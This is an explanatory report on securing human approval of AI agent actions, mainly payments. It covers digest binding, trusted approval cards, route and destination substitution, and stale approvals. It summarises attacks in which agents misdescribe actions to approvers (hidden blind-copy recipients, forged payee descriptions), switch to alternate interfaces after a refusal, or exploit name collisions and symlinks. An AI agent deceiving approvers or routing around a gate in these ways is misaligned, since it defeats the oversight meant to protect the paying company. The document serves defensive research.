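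Other implementations give some support. In the same researchers' tests, Microsoft's action-bound approval design rejected changed calls, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) rejected every attack they ran on its binding. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) reports no successes in 10,000 attempts to use an approval for a different action. However, Fatmi developed the system and tested it on one machine. Repeating the same comparison thousands of times also adds little to the first few, so the agreement between separately built systems is more persuasive than the number of attempts.

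### Where canonical forms go wrong

The comparison depends on the canonical form. If the form gives the same action two different digests, the gate refuses a legitimate payment and someone has to make the request again. The gate accepts a substitution if two different actions get the same digest.

The way a system handles numbers can make it refuse an approved action or accept a changed one. The programming language Python writes the decimal number five hundred as 500.0, while RFC 8785 writes it as 500. Microsoft's design uses Python's format, and Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a checking program written in another language. That program would then refuse the action, which is the safer error. Long numbers are more dangerous because RFC 8785 treats numbers as floating-point values, which represent every whole number exactly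 only up to about nine quadrillion. Beyond that, neighbouring numbers can round to the same value, so two 17-digit account numbers that differ in the last digit may share a digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. But the rules leave text as it is, so "500" and "500.00" count as different when written as text. Storing the amount as whole cents in a single integer field avoids both problems for ordinary payments, and AP2 also uses one integer field for the amount.

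Text can cause a similar problem. Unicode, the common standard for characters, lets systems store some accented letters either as one character or as a letter plus an accent. The two forms look identical, but RFC 8785 does not convert one into the other, so the supplier name "Café Léon" can produce two digests if two systems store it differently.

Some programs remove differences more aggressively. In a sample trace from Fatmi, three versions of a request to send an email get the same digest, although one has an extra space at the end of the message and an extra empty field. This is harmless if the system sends the canonical version, but if it sends the original, the ignored parts go out without approval. A space can change the meaning of a file name or a command. The reference system also reduces web addresses to the protocol, host, port and path, which drops anything after a question mark.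 Many services take instructions from that part of the address, so a harness that copied this rule but then used the original address would send instructions not covered by the approval.

A system that compares actions must decide which names refer to the same party. "The supplier", its registered name and its number in the accounts system may all mean one company, while two companies can share a trading name. Hashing the name as typed causes needless refusals in the first case and can confuse two payees in the second. AP2 matches payees on a merchant identifier, so a different display name cannot redirect the payment. Field names can also differ, as when one program uses "payee" and another uses "beneficiary". Schrock (2026), in *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)*, notes that digests from different formats are not directly comparable if the formats select or encode the important fields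 differently. The draft, another individual proposal, would fix a definition for each type of action. Without an agreement of this kind, a bank that receives an approval digest from a customer's system cannot check it against its own version of the payment.

The reference system refuses a payment call that contains a field the tool's description doesn't list, such as a second account. If the system dropped the field before hashing, the field could change after approval. If it included the field in the hash, the approval would cover something that neither the display nor the spending rules were written to handle. When a tool has no description at all, the system always asks for approval and marks the request to show that the description is missing.

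JSON data can contain the same field name twice. Some programs keep the first value and others keep the last, so a gate could approve 500 dollars while the bank's software reads 5,000 from the same text. RFC 8785 forbids duplicate field names.

If a call has two amount fields with different names, the manager may approve one amount while the bank uses the other, and the digest cannot detect this. For example, a call might have an "amount" of 500 and a "total" of 5,000. The digest covers both, and neither changes between approval and execution. A spending limit that adds the fields together can also fail, because a negative value in one lowers the sum. The reference system therefore allows at most one amount and one currency in a call, and never adds amounts up.

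## Approval of a wrongly described action

In a *wrongly described action*, the call stays the same from approval to execution, but the approver reads a false or incomplete description of it. For example, the approver may see a payment for invoice 1042 when the call actually pays another company. A gate that compares digests does not detect the problem, because the call that runs is the one the approval covers.

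When an action is wrongly described, the held call is the one that runs, but the screen shows the approver a different action. This differs from substitution, where the screen describes the held call correctly and another call runs in its place. The gate compares only the held call with the call that runs, so it can't detect a wrong description.

An incomplete description of an action can do as much harm as a false one. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent sends the email with a blind copy to an outside address, but tells the approver only that it is sending the report to the boss. That statement is true but omits the second recipient.

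The agent may also unwittingly repeat someone else's false description. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a web browser. Their confirmation requests may repeat the label of the button the agent is about to press, and the page's owner chooses that label. On one test page, a button marked "Save draft" sent a transfer of 5,000. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs* reported that Checkmarx researchers had found ways to make coding agents' approval dialogs look harmless when the actions behind them were dangerous.

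### Why binding does not help

Binding ties the approval to the held call, whatever the approver believed about it. If the manager's phone signs for the payment to the other company, an auditor would later see what looks like solid proof that the manager chose to pay that company. The digest, like Fatmi's, omits the agent's explanation that misled the manager. To reconstruct the mistake, the company would need a separate record of what was on the screen.

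In their formal analysis, Kodathala and colleagues separate these two claims. For a design in which the agent writes the card, they prove that every executed call has a matching signature. They also find an attack on the claim that the approver agreed to what the call does, in which the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice but the call pays 500 to an attacker.

Irshad and colleagues write the problem as a formula. Many confirmations compute the description $\sigma$ as

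$$\sigma = f(\ell, m),$$

where $\ell$ is a label from the web page and $m$ is text from the model. An attacker may influence both. They propose instead

$$\sigma = g(\theta(a), I),$$

where $\theta(a)$ stands for the true parameters of the action, such as its recipient and amount, and $I$ is the instruction the user typed. Comparing the two lets the card warn about a payee the user never mentioned. Their system does this by matching text, so it can miss a paraphrase or raise a needless warning.

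### Building the card from the call

The remedy is *trusted rendering* (property P4), in which trusted code builds the approval card from the canonical call and confines the agent's text to an area marked as untrusted. For the payment to the other company, a card modelled on the reference system of Kodathala and colleagues might read:

```
PAY 500.00 USD to "Marlow Trading"   [send_payment]
Risk note: first payment to this payee
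Arguments (names chosen by the agent)
  arg.amount_cents:  50000
  arg.currency:      "USD"
  arg.payee:         "Marlow Trading"
  arg.reference:     "invoice 1042"
Agent's explanation (UNTRUSTED, may be false)
  Paying the supplier for invoice 1042.
```

The title lists every recipient, account, web address and file path in the call, so the blind copy would appear there next to the boss's address. Without the prefix "arg.", an argument that an agent named "Verified by bank" would look like a statement from the system. Long runs of blank characters can push the important part of a value off the screen, so the card replaces each run with a marker that gives its length. It also shortens long values, with a warning and a button to show the rest.

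Different actions must produce different approval cards. The approval forms in the MCP Python SDK did not meet this requirement because the SDK passes on whatever message the server writes. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both ran after the approver accepted. AP2's sample approval card shows a name the merchant picks instead of the identifier the software checks, so two payees can look the same to the approver.

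The difference must also be one a person would notice. The reference card prints the digest, so any two cards differ somewhere, but no manager will spot a wrong payee from a string of letters and digits. Most of the agent runtimes in the audit leave the display to the developer. Only OpenClaw ships a card that makes invisible characters visible and limits the length of values.

Some calls are hard to understand even when the approval card shows them accurately. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that 31 of the 290 reports it examined involved approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A short command to run a setup script may look routine, but the script can contain anything. Wang describes a standard by Weng (2026) that addresses this case. It requires the display to include every security-relevant fact that an analyser can reliably extract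 from the action, and to mark the action as uninspectable or high-risk if the analyser cannot classify it. The approver then knows that information is missing, but has little help in deciding whether to agree.

### Language models as approvers

Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers. Each model read the user's request and then one of three displays: the agent's description alone, the trusted card with the agent's explanation, or the card without the explanation. Each model judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests four times per display, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

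In the blind-copy case, all 15 models approved the action when they read the agent's description but refused it when they read the card. One model approved the action because it matched the request "exactly", then refused it because it copied in someone the user had not asked for.

Every model refused more attacks with the card than with the description, and the overall refusal rate rose from 30 to 98 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 13 to 52 per cent with the description and from 90 to 100 per cent with the card.

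The 30 per cent depends heavily on which attacks the researchers chose. The models caught no hidden recipients, forged descriptions or padded values from the agent's text alone, because the text contained no sign of a problem. They caught all of these on the card. But they caught 96 per cent of look-alike web addresses from the text alone, because the agent had repeated the suspicious address. A test with fewer look-alike addresses would have produced a lower figure.

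The card worked least well, at 88 per cent, when it displayed a wrong but plausible value, such as an account number with two digits swapped. An approver who doesn't know the supplier's real account number also has trouble spotting such an error.

The card also led the models to refuse 16 per cent of harmless requests, while they refused none when judging from the agent's description. Most of these refusals arose because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages and files, and the card displayed it. In 88 of the 103 refusals, the model gave the placeholder as its reason, objecting, for example, that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2 per cent. The placeholders cannot explain the better detection of attacks, which would still be 92 per cent if every refusal that mentioned a placeholder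 counted as a miss. A company would still need to check how its own cards display attachments and long messages, since anything that looks odd on the card can stop legitimate work.

### Forged descriptions in AgentDojo

The researchers also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and chat tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. They replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack. In each, the agent requested the attacker's action but described it as the next step of the user's task. The researchers tested two simulated approvers, one that compared the display with the user's task and one that accepted the agent's description as true whenever it was on the screen.

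| Display | Attacks that succeeded, comparing approver | Attacks that succeeded, trusting approver |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Trusted card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Trusted card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

For the comparing approver, the card removed nearly all the successful attacks. The remaining 3 per cent were actions such as fetching a web page, which the policy allowed without approval, so no card could have stopped them. But this approver is an upper bound on how well a person could do, because it checks the entire card against the correct one and never overlooks a difference.

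The card did not help the trusting approver while it showed the agent's explanation, because this approver decided from the explanation even though the true payee was on the same screen. Hiding the explanation cut successful attacks to 5 per cent, but removing it from the card changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of the 15 language models. For a routine payment, it is probably safer to leave the explanation out, since the invoice number in the call already gives the reason for paying. Unusual actions may need an explanation, which the reference system keeps collapsed until the approver opens it.

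The payee and amount row resembles the minimum that the European payment rule requires a payer to know. This display does fairly well here, but it leaves out an email's subject and text and any extra recipients. In a separate run, the agent described its actions honestly and a third simulated approver read only the most prominent fields. That approver approved 20 per cent of attacks with the short display and 6 per cent with the full card.

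Irshad and colleagues report an even larger effect for browser agents. Across several models, attacks succeeded 78 per cent of the time without approval, 72 per cent with a confirmation based on the button's label and never with their card. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with the card as without it. But the approver was again a program, which accepted harmless-looking labels and refused everything the card marked as elevated risk. The result therefore shows that the software found and flagged the right fields in 13 attack scenarios, but it does not show whether a person would act on the warning.

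### Evidence from people

Neither Kodathala and colleagues nor Irshad and colleagues included human subjects in their evaluations, so a company cannot learn from their results how often its finance manager would notice the wrong payee.

The closest human evidence comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 80 volunteers each used one of four interfaces to approve or refuse 12 agent requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

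| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full event log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The interface that showed exact arguments is the closest to a trusted card, and its users still approved 43 per cent of the unsafe requests. That figure partly reflects the scenarios, many of which were unsafe only because of an earlier step. In one, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent built a file from the raw invoice rows and asked to send it. The screen showed the correct tool, file name and recipient, none of which revealed what the file contained.

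The consequence summary addressed this by showing that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. It may have led to fewer unsafe approvals than the plain log, but the difference is uncertain with 20 people per interface. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer, with a 95 per cent interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. Such a summary also depends on software that tracks where data came from. In a separate test, that software raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked the other six as having too little evidence to judge.

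The study supports showing people more than a short description, but it did not compare a lying agent with an honest one, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. Half of the requests were malicious, so a manager who sees one bad payment in a thousand would probably be less alert than these volunteers.

Research suggests that people are poor at noticing an agent's deception without help. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants worked with agents that attackers had compromised. With a single notice at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed anything wrong. This rose to 20.0 per cent with a constant reminder and 25.0 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work. People with technical expertise did slightly worse than the others. The participants were judging an agent's work in general, so these rates don't apply to approval cards, which ask about one action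 and display its details.

The user also has to read the approval card. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The answers were self-reported and the sample was not representative, but they suggest that even developers who review code carefully may click through approval prompts.

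## Substitution of the destination or the route

A payment can go to the wrong place even when the approval card is accurate and the system runs exactly the approved call. A call usually names its destination and leaves other software to look up where that is and how to reach it. In a *destination substitution*, the name the approver saw resolves to a different account, recipient, file or host. In a *route substitution*, the action runs through a different agent, tool, interface or server from the one approved.

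Suppose the manager approves 500 dollars to "the supplier" for invoice 1042, and expects the company's payments agent to pay through the bank's programming interface (API). If the supplier's entry in the accounts system now points to a different account, the destination has been substituted. If a different agent receives the request, or the payments agent fills in the form on the bank's website instead, the route has changed. In both cases the amount, payee name and invoice number can stay the same, so a digest of those fields still matches.

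A changed route matters even if the supplier gets its 500 dollars. The software along the way can read the payment details and send back a false confirmation. Routes may also have different default settings, so the website might add every new payee to the trusted list while the API doesn't. The approval check may exist on only one route.

### Names and identifiers

A display name is text for people to read. A *stable identifier*, such as a supplier number, refers to one party within a system and stays the same if the party changes its name. If the card shows the name but the gate checks the identifier, the approver may have one party in mind while the identifier refers to another.

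Google's payments protocol, AP2, has this problem in its sample code. Its authorisations are *mandates*, signed records of what the user permits. Kodathala and colleagues found that the payee check compares merchant identifiers, but the sample approval card shows only a name that the merchant chooses. They also found that the card doesn't limit the name's length or reveal invisible characters. If two merchants are called "Marlow Trading", the manager may sign a valid mandate for the wrong one. Checking the identifier prevents a switch only after the mandate is signed, so it can't correct this mistake. The fault is in the sample card, not the signed mandate, so a developer can fix it by showing the identifier on the card.

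The documentation is less strict than the code. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires the payee to appear in the list of allowed payees, but its example entry has only a name and a website. A developer who copies the example compares payees by those two fields, which are weaker than an identifier that the payment system assigns.

An identifier may need another lookup. In the company's accounts, "the supplier" might lead to supplier number 88, whose record contains a bank account ending in 4417. If the approval covers only number 88, anyone who can edit that record can redirect the payment without changing the approved identifier. A payment code tied to the amount and payee, as the European rules require, has the same weakness if the firm identifies the payee by a name or number that it looks up later. The approval should therefore include the last value the company's own systems look up, here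 the account number.

The gate could simply pay the approved account, but that causes trouble if the supplier has really moved to another bank. It is safer to look up the account again just before paying and compare the result with the approved one:

| What the gate does | A fraudster edits the record | The supplier changes its bank |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the name, then pays the account now on record | Pays the fraudster | Pays the new account, which nobody approved |
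| Pays the approved account without another lookup | Pays the supplier | Pays the old account, which may be closed |
| Looks up the account again and compares | Stops and asks | Stops and asks |

After the comparison, the gate has to send the bank the account number it checked. If it sends the name instead, the payment system will do a third lookup, which could return a different account number.

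None of this helps if the record was already wrong when the manager approved the payment, because both lookups then return the fraudster's account. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a threat analysis of AP2, lists the authenticity of registry records and endpoint settings as a separate requirement from the binding of the mandate, and places it in a phase before any mandate exists. For a company, that means controlling who can change a supplier's bank details and confirming changes with the supplier. The card's first-payment warning can help a little if it covers account numbers as well as recipients, as it does in the reference system of Kodathala and colleagues.

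### Links and aliases

A symbolic link is a file system entry that points to another file. Suppose the payments agent asks to save the bank's confirmation under the name "confirmation-1042". If that name is a link to the company's list of approved payees, the agent overwrites the list, although the approver saw a harmless file name. Wiz's *GhostApproval* (2026) describes variations of this problem in all six AI coding assistants Wiz tested.

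The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built follows links before it computes the digest, so the approval covers the real file. In one of their scripted attacks, the agent pointed a link at a different file after approval. As with changed arguments, the attack succeeded in every trial with an unbound approval or a one-time code, and in none with an approval bound to the call.

To follow a link, the gateway needs access to the file system that contains it. The reference system follows links only if the program that carries out the call runs on the gateway's machine. If the agent works on a laptop and the gateway is elsewhere, a program on the laptop has to do the lookup, and the agent may be able to interfere with it. The link could also change in the short interval between the second lookup and the write. Checking and writing through the same file descriptor, as Bishop and Dilger describe,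 avoids this problem.

A sender cannot always see what an alias resolves to. If the supplier's invoice address forwards mail to a group, the company's gate can check only the address. The manager can approve sending a message there, but the approval does not specify who will read it. A command name that resolves to a different program is a related problem, though it changes what the action does as well as where it goes.

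### Requests sent to the wrong agent

Agents increasingly pass tasks to other agents. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), each agent publishes an *Agent Card* that gives its name, address and abilities. The name is required, but it is meant for people to read and doesn't have to be unique. The version of A2A examined in *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kumar, 2026) also has no field for a stable identifier. If two agents are both called "payments", a harness that finds agents by name has to choose between them.

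Kumar tested how seven open-source implementations choose between agents with the same name. Six of them contact agents directly: the Python and TypeScript versions of Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), UiPath LangChain, BeeAI, Mozilla Any-Agent and AutoDev. For each of these, Kumar gave a trusted agent and a less trusted one the same name, then called the trusted agent. All six contacted the less trusted agent. Some used the first agent with a matching name, and others let a later registration replace an earlier one. The seventh, Solace Agent Mesh, sends messages through a shared broker and gave both agents the same address there. The broker's settings determine which agent would receive the message, and Kumar didn't test that step.

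Kumar kept an implementation in the study only if it had the flaw, so seven out of seven is not a failure rate. A separate review of seven other code paths found that they avoided it. Most of these rejected duplicate names, and one added a suffix to them. The Java and Go versions of Google's kit were among the safe ones, which suggests that the flaw comes from implementation choices and that A2A can be implemented without it. Agno was also safe here because it finds agents by an identifier that the operator controls, but it failed the tests for changed arguments.

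For this to work, the attacker must have an agent that the system has already admitted, or take one over. That agent must be able to choose its own name, the software must prefer it when names collide, and a later step must select the agent by name. The mix-up does little harm unless the two agents differ in what they may see or do. Kumar supplied the duplicate names by hand in the tests of Google's kit and did not show that an agent with few privileges could get such a name into a real Google Cloud registry.

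If the wrong agent receives the request to pay invoice 1042, it can read and answer the request but probably cannot make the payment. In the implementations that contact agents directly, Kumar found no case in which the wrong agent gained the trusted agent's own credentials or tools. But the wrong agent can falsely reply that it has paid, leaving the supplier unpaid while the company's records show the invoice as settled. In UiPath and BeeAI, the reply also reached a model that could use one of the host's tools, so a false reply might lead to a further action. Kumar tested this with scripted models, which shows that the path exists but not how often a real model would act on the reply.

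The experiments did not include an approval step, but an approval record that identifies the agent only as "payments" will match either agent. Kumar proposes giving each agent an identifier when the operator enrols it, tying that identifier to the agent's configured address or signing key, and using the name only for display. The harness should select credentials only after it has established the agent's identity. It should also refuse duplicate names if it still has to look agents up by name. A warning isn't enough; the Python version of Google's kit issued one and then used the first match.

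### Several interfaces to the same sink

The payments agent can change the route without any other agent being involved. A *computer-use agent* can click through graphical programs, type commands, call APIs, run scripts and use MCP servers, and several of these may lead to the same bank. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, identify seven classes of attack on such a system:

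| Attack class | For invoice 1042 |
|---|---|
| Surface omission | Nobody listed the bank's file-upload page, so payments made there skip the gate. |
| Alternate-route laundering | The gate refuses the payment through the API, so the agent tries the website. |
| Representation substitution | The payee in the actual request differs from the payee in the authorised description. |
| Route switching | The agent uses an authorisation for the API on the website. |
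| State and trace races | The supplier's account changes between authorisation and payment. |
| Cross-surface recomposition | The agent reads confidential bank details in one program and emails them from another. |
| Settlement ambiguity | The agent reuses an authorisation, or the bank's receipt is missing. |

Their defence starts with a list of routes. The operator begins at each sink and works backwards to every interface that can reach it. Software then checks that every path on the list passes through an enforcement point. If a route $r$ starts at interface $u_r$ and ends at sink $d_r$, the condition is

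$$V(\pi)\cap \mathrm{Cut}\neq\varnothing \quad\text{for every path } \pi \text{ from } u_r \text{ to } d_r,$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the set of components on the path and $\mathrm{Cut}$ is the set of enforcement points. In other words, removing the enforcement points would leave no way to the bank.

When the agent requests a payment, the system converts the request into a description of its effect that looks the same for every interface. The description has ten fields, including the operation, the recipient, the quantity and the sink. If policy allows the effect, the system issues a single-use *ticket* for one route. Just before the payment, it builds the description again from the actual request and checks, among other things, that

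$$H(e')=H(e)_{\tau}\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{rid}'=\mathrm{rid}_{\tau}.$$

Here $H(e)_\tau$ and $\mathrm{rid}_\tau$ are the effect digest and route identifier in the ticket $\tau$, and the marked values come from the request about to run. A payment through the website can pass the first test and fail the second, in which case the system permanently cancels the ticket and does not make the payment. The agent may request a new ticket for the website, and the policy decision will be the same as before if the effect and circumstances are the same.

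Two tests are needed because interfaces can handle the same request differently. The website may fill in a field that the API leaves empty, or send the payment to a different part of the bank's system. With a new ticket, the system checks the request as the website will handle it.

Zhu and Wang tested the design on 12 kinds of effect, such as sending a message or granting access, each available through five interfaces, for a total of 60 routes. They ran 1,732 scenarios through two versions of the surrounding software, and all 3,464 runs ended as specified. The system refused every attempt to get around a refusal by using another interface, and every request from an unlisted interface. In the 192 runs with a route switch, it cancelled the old ticket and acted only after issuing a new one.

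They also removed parts of the design to see which scenarios it would then get wrong:

| Controls in place | Scenarios handled as specified |
|---|---|
| A check on one interface only | 576 of 1,732 (33.3%) |
| One policy shared by all interfaces | 1,440 of 1,732 (83.1%) |
| The full design | 1,732 of 1,732 (100%) |

Most of the improvement came from applying the same policy everywhere. The shared policy still missed 96 route switches, 96 changes of state and 100 harmful combinations of steps. The route switches are weaker evidence than they look, because policy allowed the effect on both routes. They counted as errors because the design requires a new ticket, and no scenario showed a payment going wrong because it lacked one.

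Zhu and Wang wrote both the scenarios and the expected results, so the perfect score shows that the software follows its specification. The tests simulated the outside services, used requests that were already structured, and included no live agent trying to bypass the controls. Zhu and Wang have kept the code and the recorded runs private, so nobody else can check them yet. Their guarantees apply only to listed routes, so an upload page left off the list would remain open.

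### Recording the destination and the route

For the supplier's payment, the approval evidence could contain these fields in addition to the amount and invoice number:

```
payee shown:        the supplier
payee identifier:   supplier 88
account:            ending 4417 (full number in the record)
paying agent:       agent 12, with its public key
interface:          bank API, payments
intended service:   the company's bank
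```

The last field prevents one service from accepting an approval meant for another. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway can issue signed tokens that include this field. The agent's key has a similar purpose. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires such a key when a user approves a set of limits and then leaves the agent to shop alone. Another agent that obtains the mandate cannot sign purchases under it without the matching private key. The specification leaves the transfer of mandates between shopping agents for later.

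These fields protect only the routes where a gate reads them, so the company also needs a list of every way to pay from its account, such as the API, the website, a batch upload and the payment button in its accounting software. For most of these, removing the agent's login is simpler than adding a gate. A browser where an employee is still signed in to the bank is easy to overlook, and a computer-use agent may be able to use it.

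Zhu and Wang recommend evidence from both ends of the route, because a scan of the software can miss interfaces that appear only while it runs. The company could compare the bank's statement with the gate's log. A payment that is on the statement but not in the log reveals a route that nobody listed, though only after the money has gone.

### Hard case: failover to a backup server

Well-run services switch to a backup when a server fails. If the approval names one machine, every switch stops the company's payments until a manager approves them again. If the approval names no route, the payment can go anywhere after a failure. An attacker who can make the main server appear to be down could then force the payment onto a weaker route.

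A new approval seems necessary only if the switch changes something the manager saw or could reasonably have relied on. Suppose the bank moves its API to a second data centre but keeps the same service identity, accounts and checks. The payment still goes through the bank, as the manager approved, so the existing approval should be enough. Similarly, AP2 allows any party to delegate its duties, but a delegate that verifies mandates has to follow the same rules as the party it replaces.

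Switching from the API to the bank's website is a larger change because the website may apply different defaults. If the operator has listed the website as a backup and tested that it produces the same effect, a new ticket is enough and the system doesn't have to ask the manager again. Zhu and Wang's design allows this because it records the permission and the ticket separately. If the website charges a fee or adds the supplier to the trusted list, the effect is no longer the one the manager approved, and the system should ask again.

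Switching to a different payment company normally needs a new approval, because another firm would receive the supplier's details and its fees and dispute procedures may differ. The manager could avoid the interruption by approving a named backup company in advance. A payment through an unlisted route should fail, even during an outage. The agent shouldn't decide whether two routes are equivalent, because it may be the one trying to switch.

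The backup also needs a record of what the first server has already done. The main server may have paid invoice 1042 just before it stopped responding, so a new ticket could cause a second payment. In Zhu and Wang's design, all tickets for the same request share one idempotency key, and the sink accepts that key only once. This works across a failover only if both servers share the record of used keys and cancelled tickets. Zhu and Wang state this requirement for replicated sinks in one sentence and do not test it. If the bank can't confirm that its backup has this record, the company should find out whether the first payment went through before using the other route.

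## Stale state: the world changes after approval

An approval is stale when the call and the approval record are intact, but a fact that justified the decision has changed. Suppose the manager approves payment of invoice 1042 at 500 dollars, and the supplier revises the invoice to 900 before the payment runs. Nobody has tampered with the call, so the digest still matches. The approval card was accurate, and the money would go to the right account.

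If the call to the payment tool includes the amount, the company pays 500 dollars towards a 900-dollar bill, although the manager might have wanted to dispute the new total before paying any of it. If the call includes only the invoice number, 1042, and the accounts system looks up the amount, the company pays 900 dollars on an approval for 500.

Many changes to a record don't make an approval stale. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, use a condition $P(a,s)$, which is true if action $a$ is safe when the world is in state $s$. If $s_0$ is the state at approval and $s_1$ the state at execution, the approval has become stale when

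$$P(a,s_0)\ \text{is true and}\ P(a,s_1)\ \text{is false.}$$

For invoice 1042, $P$ might require the invoice to be open, unpaid and for 500 dollars. A clerk who attaches a note to the invoice changes the record but leaves $P$ true. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes an 80-pound refund under a 100-pound limit. The refund is still allowed if the limit falls to 90 pounds while it awaits approval, but loses its justification if the limit falls to 50.

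### Expiry by time and invalidation by change

An approval with an expiry time lapses at that time, regardless of what has happened since it was granted. Invalidation voids an approval as soon as a relevant fact changes, even if the approval is recent. Developers may prefer expiry because a program can check the time more easily than it can check whether an invoice is still correct.

A short time limit is not enough, because the supplier can revise the invoice one minute into a 15-minute approval. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a program acted on revoked consent because, before publishing, it checked the consent's scope, number of uses and expiry but not whether the user had withdrawn it. The missing check compares the saved value of a counter, which goes up when consent changes, with its current value.

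A short limit on an approval's age is also unnecessary. A manager may approve a 500-dollar payment three weeks before it is due. If the gate confirms on the due date that the invoice is still open, unpaid and for the same amount, the approval's age alone is no reason to refuse the payment. A 15-minute limit would only make the manager approve the same payment again with no new information.

Expiry is still useful for facts that the gate cannot look up again, and it limits the harm from facts that nobody thought to list. Sometimes the deadline is itself one of the facts, as when a supplier's quote is valid until Friday. Different facts also age at different rates. Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *WirelessOpsAgent*, give each measurement in a wireless network its own limit. If the system observed field $k$ at time $t_k$, it may use the value at time $t$ only if

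$$t-t_k\le\delta_k,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the limit for that field. A calculated value takes the age of its oldest input. By the same rule, a dollar amount that a program calculates today from last week's exchange rate is a week old.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their agent's rate of unsafe execution was 10.3 per cent, against 82.2 per cent for the safest alternative they tested. Time limits account for only part of this difference, because the agent also checked units, missing data and conflicting sources, and only 120 of the 600 test episodes concerned freshness alone.

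### Agents that act on old observations

Agents can act on outdated facts even without an approval step. Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench to study this. They started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo and removed those based on planted instructions and those with fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. They marked 56 of these by hand as potentially vulnerable because an early call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call depends on it not having changed.

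They tested three countermeasures, using GPT-4o as the main model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25 per cent of vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions, but only 14 per cent in the agent's own plans. The third countermeasure merged risky pairs into single tools, so the model no longer reasoned between the two calls. With all three, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 per cent, and the average gap between the calls fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

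If those percentages refer to all 66 tasks, the number of vulnerable runs fell from about eight to five, a change too small to conclude much from. The 12 per cent is also hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans. It may count only the runs that the monitor flagged, since 14 per cent of 55 is about eight. In that case, most of the vulnerable runs went uncounted. The benchmark identifies places where a change could cause harm, but does not measure how often agents make a wrong decision after a real change.

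Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested what happens when facts change. They gave ten open-source browser agents 14 cases, nine on pages they had built and five on live sites such as eBay and Yahoo Finance. In one case, the user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket only if it costs $600 or less. The price is $500 when the agent reads the page, then rises to $700 while the model is still deciding.

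All ten agents failed every case in which data changed or a time limit ran out. Three agents handled pop-ups and shifting layouts because they select a button by its identity on the page instead of its position on the screen. Selecting by identity didn't help them when the price changed but the button stayed the same.

Jiang and colleagues then built a defence that records changes to the page while the model plans and checks that record just before the click. They tested it on one agent that had failed all 14 cases. Over ten runs of each case, the defence prevented every failure. Warning the model in writing about page updates made no measurable difference.

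The defence still leaves about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click. Suppose the planning time is equally likely to take any value between $a$ and $b$ seconds, and the remaining gap lasts $w$ seconds. An attacker who schedules one page change can hit the gap with probability at most

$$\frac{w}{b-a}.$$

With a gap of 0.13 seconds and planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, the attack has at most a 2.6 per cent chance of success. It succeeded in two of 1,000 trials when the attacker used a fixed time and in three of 1,000 when the time was random. These odds assume the attacker doesn't know when the agent will click.

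The defence also detects only changes that reach the page. If the seller raises the price on its server but the open page doesn't update, the monitor records no change. Harmless changes, such as a new advertisement, can also stop a legitimate click. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but do not measure how often it happens.

### From re-reading to a single operation

The weakest defence is to re-read the facts before using them. The gate fetches invoice 1042, confirms that the total is still 500 dollars, and sends the payment. If a revision arrives after the accounts system returns the invoice but before the payment takes effect, the gate won't detect it.

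Zheng and colleagues measured this gap in the PostgreSQL database with 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role. When they forced a change into the gap, unsafe writes occurred in 45.5 per cent of cases with re-reading, the same share as with no check. When changes came at random times, the share with re-reading was never above 0.2 per cent. Re-reading is therefore a reasonable precaution against accidental changes, but not against someone who can choose when to make the change.

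A stronger method is to bind the approval to a *state version*, a number that goes up with every edit to the record. The approval evidence then records that the manager approved the payment when invoice 1042 was at version 17. Because any edit changes the version, the gate also detects edits to fields that nobody listed for re-reading. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses this kind of binding and makes each user confirmation valid for only one proposal and one revision of the state.

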